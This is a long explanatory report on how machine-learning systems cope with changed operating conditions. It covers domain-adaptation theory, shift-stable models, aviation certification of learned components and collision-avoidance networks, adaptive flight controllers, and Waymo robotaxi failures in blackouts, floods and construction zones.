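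A few correct answers from the place of use would show whether the error rate has changed. If the new user marks 100 randomly chosen messages, the filter should have misfiled about 2 of them if nothing has changed, but at least 18 on average in the newsletter case. The ordinary held-out guarantee applies to this test because the messages come from the distribution where the filter is used. So how soon the true outcomes arrive, within weeks for flu or after years for Florida's lawsuits, matters about as much as how stable the environment is.

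### Why a better algorithm would not solve the problem

Domain adaptation means adjusting a model to a new distribution, usually with few or no labeled examples from it. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) state in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that this is impossible without assumptions, although principled methods are possible under strict conditions such as covariate shift.

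Zhao gives the simplest proof, which concerns missing coverage. Suppose 10% of the inputs in use are of a kind that never appears in the training data. Imagine two worlds that produce identical training data but have opposite correct answers for those unfamiliar inputs. An algorithm produces the same model in both worlds, so the model's answer to any unfamiliar input is wrong in one of them. Its error rates in the two worlds must add up to at least 10%, so in one of them the error is at least 5%, no matter how much data is collected from the same source.

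The problem remains even if the correct answer for each input never changes, as *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows. Its example is like a long street where the correct answer is always 0 for odd-numbered houses and 1 for even-numbered houses. The developers collect training data only on the odd side and use the model only on the even side. The model picks a cut-off point along the street and answers 1 for every house before it and 0 for every house after it.

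A cut-off at the start of the street gives every house the answer 0. This model makes no errors on the odd side and is wrong about every house on the even side. The relation between house and answer has not changed, so this is pure covariate shift. The divergence is also close to zero, because odd and even numbers are spread along the street in almost the same way and a model that can only cut the street into stretches cannot tell them apart. The bound is still satisfied, but only because no single cut-off works for both sides, which makes λ close to 1. Ben-David and colleagues add that the example still holds if the training data include a tiny share of even-numbered houses, so including a few of them is not enough to cover the even side.

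Their general theorems apply to every algorithm that is given no correct answers from the place of use. Even if the correct answer for each input is the same in training and in use, such an algorithm cannot guarantee success merely because the inputs look similar, or merely because some model in a known, simple class would do well in both places. A better proof therefore could not remove either the divergence or λ from the bound.

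These theorems also limit the reweighting method that worked for the hypothetical bank. That bank had only two kinds of applicants and plenty of past examples of each. A real loan application contains income, age, occupation, address and much else, so a new application may combine them in a way that has never occurred before. The assumption that identical applications carry identical risk is then nearly useless, because hardly any applications are identical. Ben-David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that look the same in all the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the model in one and makes it much worse in the other.

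Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they also find that in some settings, most of this data can be unlabelled examples from the place of use, which are often cheap to collect.

These are all worst-case results, and the impossibility paper notes that adaptation clearly works in practice for animals, people and machines. The theorems rule out a guarantee from the data alone. Any guarantee also requires assuming that a particular relation will hold in the new environment, and a regulator can ask which relation that is and why anyone should believe it will hold.

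The 2010 bound is still Zhao's starting point in 2026, but he also describes a newer approach called testable learning. The learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from the place of use, and it must either produce an accurate model or reject the new data. Allowing rejection avoids the impossibility results, much as a car may be designed not to drive outside its operational design domain. The approach is useful when the inputs have changed, but in the newsletter case the new user's mail has the same distribution as the group's, so a test on the inputs gives no grounds for rejecting it. A guarantee for accepted data must still depend on an assumption about the answers.

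### Models that use only lasting relations

A stable environment is not necessary for good performance either. Suppose invoices make up 10% of the group's mail and 50% of the new user's. Two filters that differ only in how they treat invoices disagree on 10% of one mailbox and 50% of the other, so the divergence is at least 0.80 and the bound is above 0.40. But if the trained filter misfiles 2% of invoices and 2% of everything else, it will misfile 2% of the new user's mail. A rule based on how much the mailboxes differ would ban this filter even though it works.

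Developers can also build a model with such changes in mind. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions and the Tradeoff Between Stability and Performance* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) defines a shift-stable model as one that predicts only from relations that stay the same across a stated set of environments. The paper illustrates the need for such a model with a well-known case. To help doctors decide whom to admit, researchers trained a model on hospital patients with pneumonia to predict who would die. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care.

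Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose that, without intensive care, pneumonia kills 16% of patients with asthma and 10% of the others, and that intensive care halves both rates. The hospital sends 95% of asthma patients to intensive care but only 10% of the others. Then 8.4% of the asthma patients die, compared with 9.5% of the others, and asthma looks protective. A held-out test on more patients from the same hospital would show the same pattern. But if doctors sent asthma patients home because of the model's predictions, those patients would have a 16% risk of death, about twice the model's estimate.

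The hospital's policy could have been perfectly stable for decades, and someone inspecting the hospital before deployment would have found nothing unpredictable. The model was dangerous because its intended use would replace that policy.

If the data record who received intensive care, the model can avoid this problem by learning the death rate for each combination of asthma and intensive care. In this example, those four rates stay the same under any admission policy. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone can then look up the risk without intensive care, which is 16% for patients with asthma and 10% for other patients.

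Leaving out the unreliable variable is often not enough. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking causes lung cancer, but the data do not record who smokes. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, so an ordinary model learns to treat aspirin use as a sign of cancer. This fails at a hospital with a different prescribing policy. Removing aspirin from the model does not help, because aspirin relieves chest pain, so what a patient's pain indicates about cancer also depends on who gets aspirin.

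Their solution, the surgery estimator, removes the prescribing policy from the calculation and keeps the aspirin:

P(cancer | pain, aspirin set by hand) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

The left side is the probability of cancer if someone had assigned the aspirin directly, so that taking it was unrelated to smoking. The right side depends only on how common cancer is and how cancer and aspirin affect pain. Suppose 2% of patients have cancer. Among patients taking aspirin, chest pain occurs in 30% of those with cancer and 5% of those without it. Among patients not taking aspirin, the figures are 60% and 20%. A patient with chest pain then has about an 11% chance of cancer if they take aspirin and about 6% if they don't, because pain that persists despite a painkiller is a stronger sign of cancer. Neither number depends on how doctors decide who gets aspirin.

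The method needs a causal diagram in which the developers mark every mechanism that might differ elsewhere. It protects against changes of any size in the marked mechanisms, but not in the unmarked ones. If cancer itself were more common at the new hospital, this formula would be wrong, and the developers would have to mark that difference too and use another formula. Developers of shift-stable models therefore still have to make predictions about the environment, but only about whether specific relations will last, which people can check more easily than whether a whole hospital is predictable.

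Developers without a reliable diagram can compare data from several environments and keep the relations that hold in all of them. Zhao gives the example of a shortcut, a feature that matches the correct answer in most training examples but not for any lasting reason. If the shortcut works equally well in every training environment, developers cannot tell from the data that it is a shortcut. Variety in training is therefore valuable. Even a long record from one unchanging environment contains no evidence about which of the model's clues would still work after a change.

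### The cost in average accuracy

A shift-stable model does not use clues that are often useful but unreliable in the long run. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria measured the effect on accuracy using 17,379 hourly records from a bike-hire scheme, covering two years. They trained models on one season to predict the number of rentals from the weather, then tested them on the other three. One model used all the weather variables, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which a statistical procedure had found to have a stable relation to rentals. The table gives mean squared errors for predictions of the square root of hourly rentals.

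| | All weather variables | Stable variables only |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, same season | 37 | 41 |
| Average error, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of errors, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The ordinary model was more accurate on average even in seasons it had never seen, but its errors varied three times as widely as the stable model's. The comparison somewhat favours the stable model, because the procedure that chose its variables used data from all four seasons. Developers preparing for an unknown environment would not have data from it.

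The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests on the same bike data, where its designers had to guess the causal diagram. In another test, its error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary linear regression.

Simulations by Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria show when trading accuracy for stability is worthwhile. They randomly varied the strength of one unstable relation around its training value of 5. The ordinary model did better on average when the standard deviation was below about 3.1, but its worst result was worse than the stable model's at every level of variation they tried. A bike-hire company that can tolerate a bad week should probably use all the weather data. For a model that decides who gets a hospital bed, the worst case may matter more than the average, so the stable but less accurate model could be the safer choice in the same environment.

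## Frozen models in aircraft

Aviation regulators apply a strict version of the predictability criterion. In March 2024 the European agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning that covers only frozen models. Developers must document the conditions of use in detail, and the agency will not yet accept learned models in the most safety-critical functions. The guidance is a concept paper without the force of law, but according to EASA's 2023 roadmap, the agency was already applying earlier papers in the series to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules do not cover.

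High-altitude flight seems to meet the criterion easily as long as the aircraft is undamaged. There are no pedestrians or buildings at 30,000 feet, pilots follow published rules, and most aircraft broadcast their position. But an aircraft that loses part of its tail behaves in ways nobody could list beforehand. Some control engineers therefore want a controller that keeps adjusting itself in flight, a type the guidance leaves out.

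### One domain for the aircraft and one for the network

In the car industry, the operational design domain (ODD) describes the operating conditions for the whole vehicle. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system, such as its altitudes, airspace and weather, the operational domain (OD). It reserves ODD for the learned component, which is the model together with the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that a car maker's ODD therefore corresponds to EASA's OD.

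The learned component needs its own list of operating conditions, separate from the aircraft's, because it receives those conditions as sensor data. A flight manual can require daylight, but the output of a network that reads camera images also depends on the sun's angle and the camera's resolution and mounting.

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center demonstrate the translation on pyCASX, an experimental program that warns pilots when another aircraft is on a collision course with theirs. Its vertical part advises them to climb or descend, and its horizontal part advises them to turn. The table compares some of the conditions for the whole program with those for the vertical part.

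| Condition | Whole system (OD) | Vertical component (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Difference between the aircraft, up to 10,000 ft |
| Latitude and longitude | Any | Not listed |
| Vertical speed | Up to 5,000 ft/min, up or down | The same |
| Bad weather | Excluded | Not listed |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Not listed | 0 to 60 s |
| GPS error | Not listed | None |
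| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 s |

The ODD omits absolute altitude because only the difference in altitude matters for a collision. The limit of 10,000 feet on that difference follows from the other rows. If one aircraft descends at 5,000 feet per minute and the other climbs at the same rate, they close 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds that the component looks ahead. The horizontal component has a similar limit of about 122,000 feet, or 20 nautical miles, which is the distance that two aircraft flying towards each other at 600 knots each close in a minute.

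### Showing that the data cover the domain

Because nobody can trace a network's weights back to requirements, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which relies mostly on data. Developers list every parameter of the component's operational design domain with its range and distribution, and link it to the system's operational domain where they can. They have to show that their data are complete and representative across those ranges, and test how well the model performs on unseen data and whether it remains robust in all foreseeable conditions. Once the system is in service, they use the same list to decide what to monitor.

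Checking each parameter's range separately can give a false impression of coverage. Suppose a component has six parameters and developers divide each range into ten intervals. Ten well-chosen examples could include a value from all sixty intervals while leaving 999,990 of the million combinations empty.

The ranges can also include combinations of values that never occur. For example, the domain in the pyCASX table includes an aeroplane at 60,000 feet with zero airspeed. EASA expects developers to record such dependencies between parameters, but Werner and colleagues concede that their format cannot express them. It also cannot express conditions that depend on time.

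The distributions are harder to specify than the ranges. Werner and colleagues criticise another research group for leaving them out of an ODD, but their own tables give a distribution only for parameters that never vary and leave the rest until someone has collected the data. If developers copy a distribution from their own data, they cannot use it to check whether those data are representative. They would need an independent source, such as radar records of real traffic. Even these records would contain few near-collisions, so developers would have to simulate the encounters that matter most.

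In service, a monitor can compare each incoming value with its declared range and flag those outside it, such as an intruder aircraft's speed of 650 knots, but it cannot flag a condition that nobody listed. Werner and colleagues note that robust methods for verifying a learned model's outputs during operation are lacking, so the monitor checks only the inputs.

After raising an alarm, the system still has to do something safe. One option is to switch to a simpler backup. The FAA lists this as a research topic and asks why a backup that can guarantee safe behaviour isn't the primary system. Sometimes the reason is that the backup can do less. For example, one that levels the wings and holds altitude may be safe for a minute but unable to fly the route. A backup for collision avoidance is harder to find, since holding altitude may cause the collision.

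### Replacing a two-gigabyte table

Airliners have carried collision-avoidance systems for decades. The older system, TCAS, uses logic that engineers designed around particular scenarios. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that engineers compute in advance. They use a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move over the next minute or so to rate each possible piece of advice in each situation by its expected outcome. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the best rating.

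The table for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, takes up about two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers at Stanford University therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. This task is unusually favourable for a learned model because the developers, unlike someone forecasting next month's flu cases, already have the right answer for every entry and can compare all of them with the network's output. The relation between input and answer also cannot change unless someone replaces the table.

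The compression loses some information, so a network's advice sometimes differs from the table's. Werner and colleagues describe a remedy called Safety Net, which combines the networks with a sparse lookup table. The hybrid uses less memory than the full table but gives the same advice.

MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning in aviation, used only six inputs to define the operational design domain (ODD) of the ACAS Xu networks.

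| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Time until the aircraft are too close | 0 to 101 s |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 499 to 185,318 ft |
| Direction of the other aircraft | −3.14 to 3.14 |
| Heading of the other aircraft, relative to one's own | −3.14 to 3.14 |
| Own speed | 50 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

Werner and colleagues criticize MLEAP for giving no units, but their own caption gives the speeds in feet per minute, while the networks use feet per second. The top speed of 1,200 is about 711 knots in feet per second but only about 12 knots in feet per minute. A data engineer who trusted the caption would collect the wrong encounters, and no later check against the ODD would reveal the error.

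### Checking every encounter in a region

With six inputs, an engineer can describe a whole class of encounters in a few inequalities. Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford did this in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. One region contains every encounter in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead, and flying fast towards one's own aircraft. For most of the networks, they proved that "clear of conflict" is never the preferred advice in this region.

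The proof uses the simple structure of the networks. Each has 300 internal units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

output = max(0, weighted sum).

With each unit fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check over a region. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

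However, most patterns cannot occur within a small region. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), and the region limits a to between 0 and 1 and b to between 3 and 4. Then 2a − b is at most −1, so the unit is off everywhere in the region and the program can replace it with zero. Reluplex rules out patterns this way and splits the problem into cases only when it has to.

Such a proof is stronger than a test score, which holds only while the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. The proof covers every point in the region, however often it occurs, so the mix of encounters in deployment can change without invalidating it, as long as the encounters stay within the region's limits.

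The method does not extend easily to cameras. Dividing each input into ten intervals produces a million cells for six inputs, but 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels. Engineers also have no set of inequalities on pixel values that defines "a wet runway at dusk". Researchers can prove that small changes to a particular photograph do not alter a network's answer, but this covers only images close to photographs they already have. Large networks are another obstacle, because proof time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

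A failed proof can also be useful. In one case, Reluplex found an encounter in which a network's advice was inconsistent with the table. The researchers had seen the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. Retraining was possible because they could state the right advice.

### Wrong positions, slow pilots and helicopters

The proof covers only the six numbers that reach the network, and these may not match the real encounter. Werner and colleagues assume zero GPS error because GPS is very accurate and, at high altitude, only uncommon events such as solar storms cause large errors. In recent years, airline crews near conflict zones have also encountered deliberate jamming and false GPS signals. A false position can fall within the declared range, and then neither the range monitor nor the proof protects against it.

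They also assume that pilots react instantly, as earlier research on these networks did. If a pilot takes five seconds to begin a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft ends up about 167 feet lower than the calculation assumed. Safety researchers commonly count an encounter as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so the delay alone could turn a safe encounter into one. A developer of a certified product would have to replace these research simplifications with realistic values.

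The behaviour of the other aircraft is harder to predict. The six inputs to MLEAP do not include that aircraft's type, so MLEAP's ODD includes helicopters, while the ODD for pyCASX is limited to aeroplanes. A helicopter and an aeroplane with the same position, speed and heading may do very different things in the next ten seconds. Werner and colleagues also require one's own aircraft to be able to turn by at least 3 degrees per second, because the best advice may be different for an aircraft that turns more slowly.

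A network that reproduces the table perfectly also reproduces its assumptions about air traffic. If many small drones began to use the same airspace, the table could become wrong even though the network still reproduced it perfectly. Formal verification shifts the question of predictability from the network to the traffic model behind it. This is still an improvement, because engineers can read the traffic model and compare it with radar records.

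### A limit on how much depends on the model

Even in a well-defined domain, EASA's 2024 guidance restricts learned models according to how serious a failure could be. Aviation engineers give each function a design assurance level based on the effect of its failure: A for failures that could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for those with no effect on safety. The guidance initially accepts components trained by supervised learning (from examples with correct answers) only at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers, the limit is level D. Developers also should not reduce the assurance level of any item within the learned component.

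EASA attributes the limits to a lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to meet its hardest objectives. Testing alone could not make up for this. For large airliners, regulators want any catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free test hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The usual limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours, which 100 aircraft could demonstrate by flying 3,000 hours each without such a failure.

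Existing collision avoidance software generally needs level B, so a network that gives the advice by itself would be too critical for the limits in EASA's 2024 guidance, even though such networks have some of the best proofs available for any neural network. EASA therefore considers the severity of a failure as well as predictability. The FAA also considers both, and suggests that the less demanding level D may be enough for functions that could cause loss of control of a small uncrewed aircraft, since little is at stake if it crashes.

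### From guidance towards rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA took a first step towards turning the guidance into regulation. In response to the European Union's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month public consultation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at the two lower levels of autonomy. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it may act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each field of aviation.

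EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the responsible person may be at a remote location or absent. The list of operating conditions is more important at Level 3. At Level 2 a pilot may notice an unlisted problem and take over, but without a pilot the system has to recognise that it is outside the listed conditions and find a safe response.

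Adding reinforcement learning does not in itself mean that models may learn in flight, because a developer can let a model practise millions of landings in a simulator and then freeze it before the first real one. The 2024 guidance covers only models that are "'frozen' at the time of approval" and explicitly excludes online learning, meaning learning that continues in operation. Neither EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 nor its summary of the 2025 proposal mentions a change on this point.

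Industry is writing a joint standard for certifying learned systems, called ARP6983 by the American engineering society SAE and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA's 2024 roadmap gave no date for an SAE and EUROCAE standard on learned AI. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues still described the joint standard as forthcoming, with first publication expected that year.

### Learned and learning systems at the FAA

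Once a frozen model has passed its safety assessment, the FAA treats it much like other aircraft equipment. If operating conditions later move outside the range the developer considered, the agency would deal with this under the existing programme for safety problems in service. In July 2024, the agency thought that regulators and industry might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years.

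The FAA expected work on systems that continue to learn to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, and gave it a lower priority. It worries that such a system could learn from an anomaly or a false reading and become less safe than the version it started from. Possible solutions include continuous performance monitoring and recurrent certification, which may need new regulations. Handling the two kinds of system separately means that problems with learning systems need not delay the approval of frozen ones, but aircraft may have to do without adaptation in the situations where it would help most.

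### Adapting to damage in the air

An aircraft's elevator is the surface that pitches its nose up or down. Suppose that moving the elevator by one degree normally produces a pitch rate of two degrees per second. To produce four degrees per second, a controller moves it by two degrees. If damage halves the elevator's effect, the same movement produces only two degrees per second. This is a concept shift, because the same situation now requires a different elevator movement. An adaptive controller can detect the lost effect by comparing the expected pitch rate with the measured one, and move the elevator by four degrees instead.

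Feedback in a fixed controller also corrects part of such an error, and engineers can prepare fixed settings for failures they expect. The case for adaptation therefore depends on unforeseen damage.

In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural network in the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter. The network changed its weights during flight to reduce the difference between the aircraft's actual response and the desired one. Engineers simulated a failure by locking one of the movable tail surfaces, and pilots then tried to fly in formation with and without the adaptation. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but that in roll it showed a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements reinforce each other.

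The experiment is evidence that a network can adapt to a sudden change quickly enough to be useful in a real aircraft. It is weaker evidence about unpredictable damage, because the engineers chose the failure. It also shows that adaptation can create a new problem while solving the old one, partly because the pilot adapts at the same time.

An earlier, more serious failure destroyed an X-15 rocket plane and killed its pilot, Michael Adams, on 15 November 1967. The X-15 flew from dense air almost into space, so the effect of its control surfaces varied enormously during each flight. Of the three X-15s, Adams's had an adaptive controller that continually adjusted its gain, meaning how strongly it responded to an error. It raised the gain until it detected a small oscillation, then lowered it. After an electrical disturbance, Adams let the aircraft drift off its heading, and it entered a spin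 at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin, but the controller then began a sustained oscillation that prevented it from reducing its pitch gain as the air became denser. The pitching grew more violent until the aircraft broke apart.

The X-15 accident shows that an adaptive controller has an operating domain of its own. The designers had prepared the controller for large changes in air density, but its method of adjusting the gain depended on the oscillation dying away when it should. The accident does not prove that adaptive controllers are generally unsafe, because it began with other problems and the controller had worked on dozens of earlier flights. The controller was also not a neural network, and it adjusted only its gains.

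Adaptation can fail in a similar way in the elevator example. Suppose the elevator is undamaged but a faulty sensor reports only half the true pitch rate. The controller receives the same readings as before, doubles its command and pitches the aircraft at eight degrees per second instead of four. A frozen rule that ignored the sensor would have produced the correct rate. To adapt safely, the controller has to identify which part of its environment has changed, and the measurements may not contain that information.

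Engineers can reduce the risk by limiting how far the adaptive part may alter a command. If it can move the elevator by at most one extra degree, they can test in advance whether the aircraft remains controllable with the worst one-degree error. They then need assurance only for the limit, whatever the network learns. In the example, however, restoring full control after the damage would take two extra degrees, so the limit that contains the effect of a faulty sensor would also prevent a full recovery.

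## Robotaxis in floods, blackouts and roadworks

A driverless taxi shares its route with children, cyclists, roadworks and police officers who direct traffic by hand, unlike an aircraft at high altitude. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Between December 2025 and November 2026 its cars failed in several unusual situations, and the company had to explain some of the failures in recall filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo's software combines learned networks with detailed maps and conventional code. The filings do not identify which part was at fault, so they are evidence about the whole car and only indirectly about its learned models.

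### Who sets a robotaxi's limits

A robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) might include every surface street in a mapped area and freeways up to 65 miles per hour, by day or night, but exclude snow and heavy rain. SAE's standard on levels of driving automation, J3016, covers what should happen at the edge of this domain. A Level 3 system may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 system such as Waymo's must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which usually means stopping where other traffic is unlikely to hit it.

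A limit on where a robotaxi drives is easier to keep than a limit on the weather it drives in. The route planner can exclude any route that leaves the mapped area, but a storm can reach a car during a trip. The operator therefore has to call its cars in before the storm arrives or rely on each car to find a safe place to stop.

J3016 defines terms but does not set the limits of an ODD. No US federal agency approves a robotaxi's ODD before service begins. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and require a recall if a defect emerges later. States control access to the roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires permit applicants to describe their ODD and certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules the DMV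 adopted on 28 April 2026 also let it impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet.

Waymo decides when and where its cars drive, within its permits. The company expands in steps, with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo can also narrow its own limits within hours.

### The San Francisco power cut

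On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

Dark traffic lights were within the cars' operating domain, and Waymo had designed the cars to treat them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the outage. But a car sometimes sent staff a request to confirm its choice before it crossed. Waymo had introduced this check when its fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests formed a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and brought its cars back to their depots in waves.

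As an invented example of such a backlog, suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a blackout raises the number to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. This happens even though every car has correctly recognised that its traffic light is out and the staff are working as fast as ever, so a test of one car at one dark intersection would not have revealed the problem.

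Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This shortens the queue for human checks, but it also removes some of the checks that the company had added out of caution.

### Once in 100,000 trips

Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, a spokesperson said in Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. At that scale, a condition that arises once in 100,000 trips arises about

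500,000 × 1/100,000 = 5

times a week. A person who makes three trips a day would meet it once in about 91 years, and a trial of 10,000 trips would have a 90% chance of missing it altogether. In spring 2024, when the company gave about 50,000 trips a week, according to a statement in TechYes, the same condition would have arisen once a fortnight. A growing fleet therefore meets rare conditions more and more often even if the roads do not change.

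An average of five events a week could come from events spread over the year or from a single cluster. If they occur independently, a week with more than 12 comes only about once in ten years, and a small support team can deal with them one by one. If a single blackout instead produced all 260 of the year's events in one afternoon, the rate per trip would be the same, but the operator would need enough staff and tow trucks for 260 cars at once.

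Errors can also cluster, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. When a road floods, some human drivers turn back and others drive on, but the robotaxis may all make the same mistake. The statistical guarantees for held-out tests assume independent examples, so 7,000 dark traffic signals in one blackout are much weaker evidence than 7,000 in separate outages.

Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, engineering professors who study the safety of automated vehicles, argued that robotaxi operators should face additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Reuters reported their views in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman said. Under their proposal, the rest of the fleet counts as part of each car's deployment environment. This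 seems right, because the other cars determined how long each one waited.

### Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

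The car had recognised the hazard and responded wrongly, so a shift detector, which checks for inputs unlike the training data, would have added little. The road was also within Waymo's operating limits, because the company excluded such conditions only after the event. The filing gives no reason for the car's response. A plausible one is that most water on a road is a puddle, and a car that stopped for every puddle would block traffic whenever it rained. The danger depends mainly on the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface.

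Waymo changed its weather controls and maps the same day to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It then recalled all 3,791 cars with the software. None had to visit a garage, because Waymo owned them and had already applied the change. The new limits were only an interim remedy, and in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the permanent one.

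Nine days later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and Waymo's monitoring relied partly on these alerts. An unoccupied car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", according to a company statement quoted by Quartz (2026). The car had to be recovered, and the water delayed what Waymo called "a handful" of others. The Next Web concluded that the interim limits had not been enough.

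A passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church parking lot. Pulling over is a common way to reach a minimal risk condition, but it depends on the roadside being safer than the road. This is usually true but may not be in a flood, so this fallback needs its own list of conditions in which it works.

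The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by bad weather, such as one from a burst water main, but got no answer. Weather limits cannot keep a car away from such a flood, so the car would have to recognise the danger and respond correctly by itself, which the car in San Antonio had failed to do.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Freeways seem more predictable than city streets because they have no traffic lights or crossings and very few pedestrians. Waymo began driving passengers on them in California in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in April 2026 because they did not recognise the signs. The road authorities had planned these closures, so anyone with the schedule could have predicted them, but the cars did not act on that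 information.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the priority was wrong, recognising the zone would not have been enough, as in San Antonio. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger, Elliot Slade, described construction signs and lights and said that the car sped up.

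The freeways were inside Waymo's declared domain, although no car should have been in the closed lanes. Waymo stopped its freeway service, recalled 3,871 cars and updated the software. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

Despite the fix, eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that Waymo narrowed its freeway operations on 6 November to avoid closures, but three more cars drove into coned-off construction areas on 9 November. Waymo says none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

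On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited their repeated entries into construction zones and a car that had tried to pass police vehicles while they held back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo can return to the state's freeways once it shows that its cars detect and respond to such situations. The company also withdrew from freeways in other states. The DMV had gone further in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of a rival, Cruise, altogether.

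California thus barred the cars from the roads that seem more predictable and left them on city streets. Speed explains part of this. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 95 feet every second, and a closed lane may contain workers on foot. Regularity may also be a disadvantage, because a road where almost nothing unusual happens provides few examples of exceptions. A fleet can drive a million freeway miles and still collect little data on closed lanes at night.

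### The November storms and recalls

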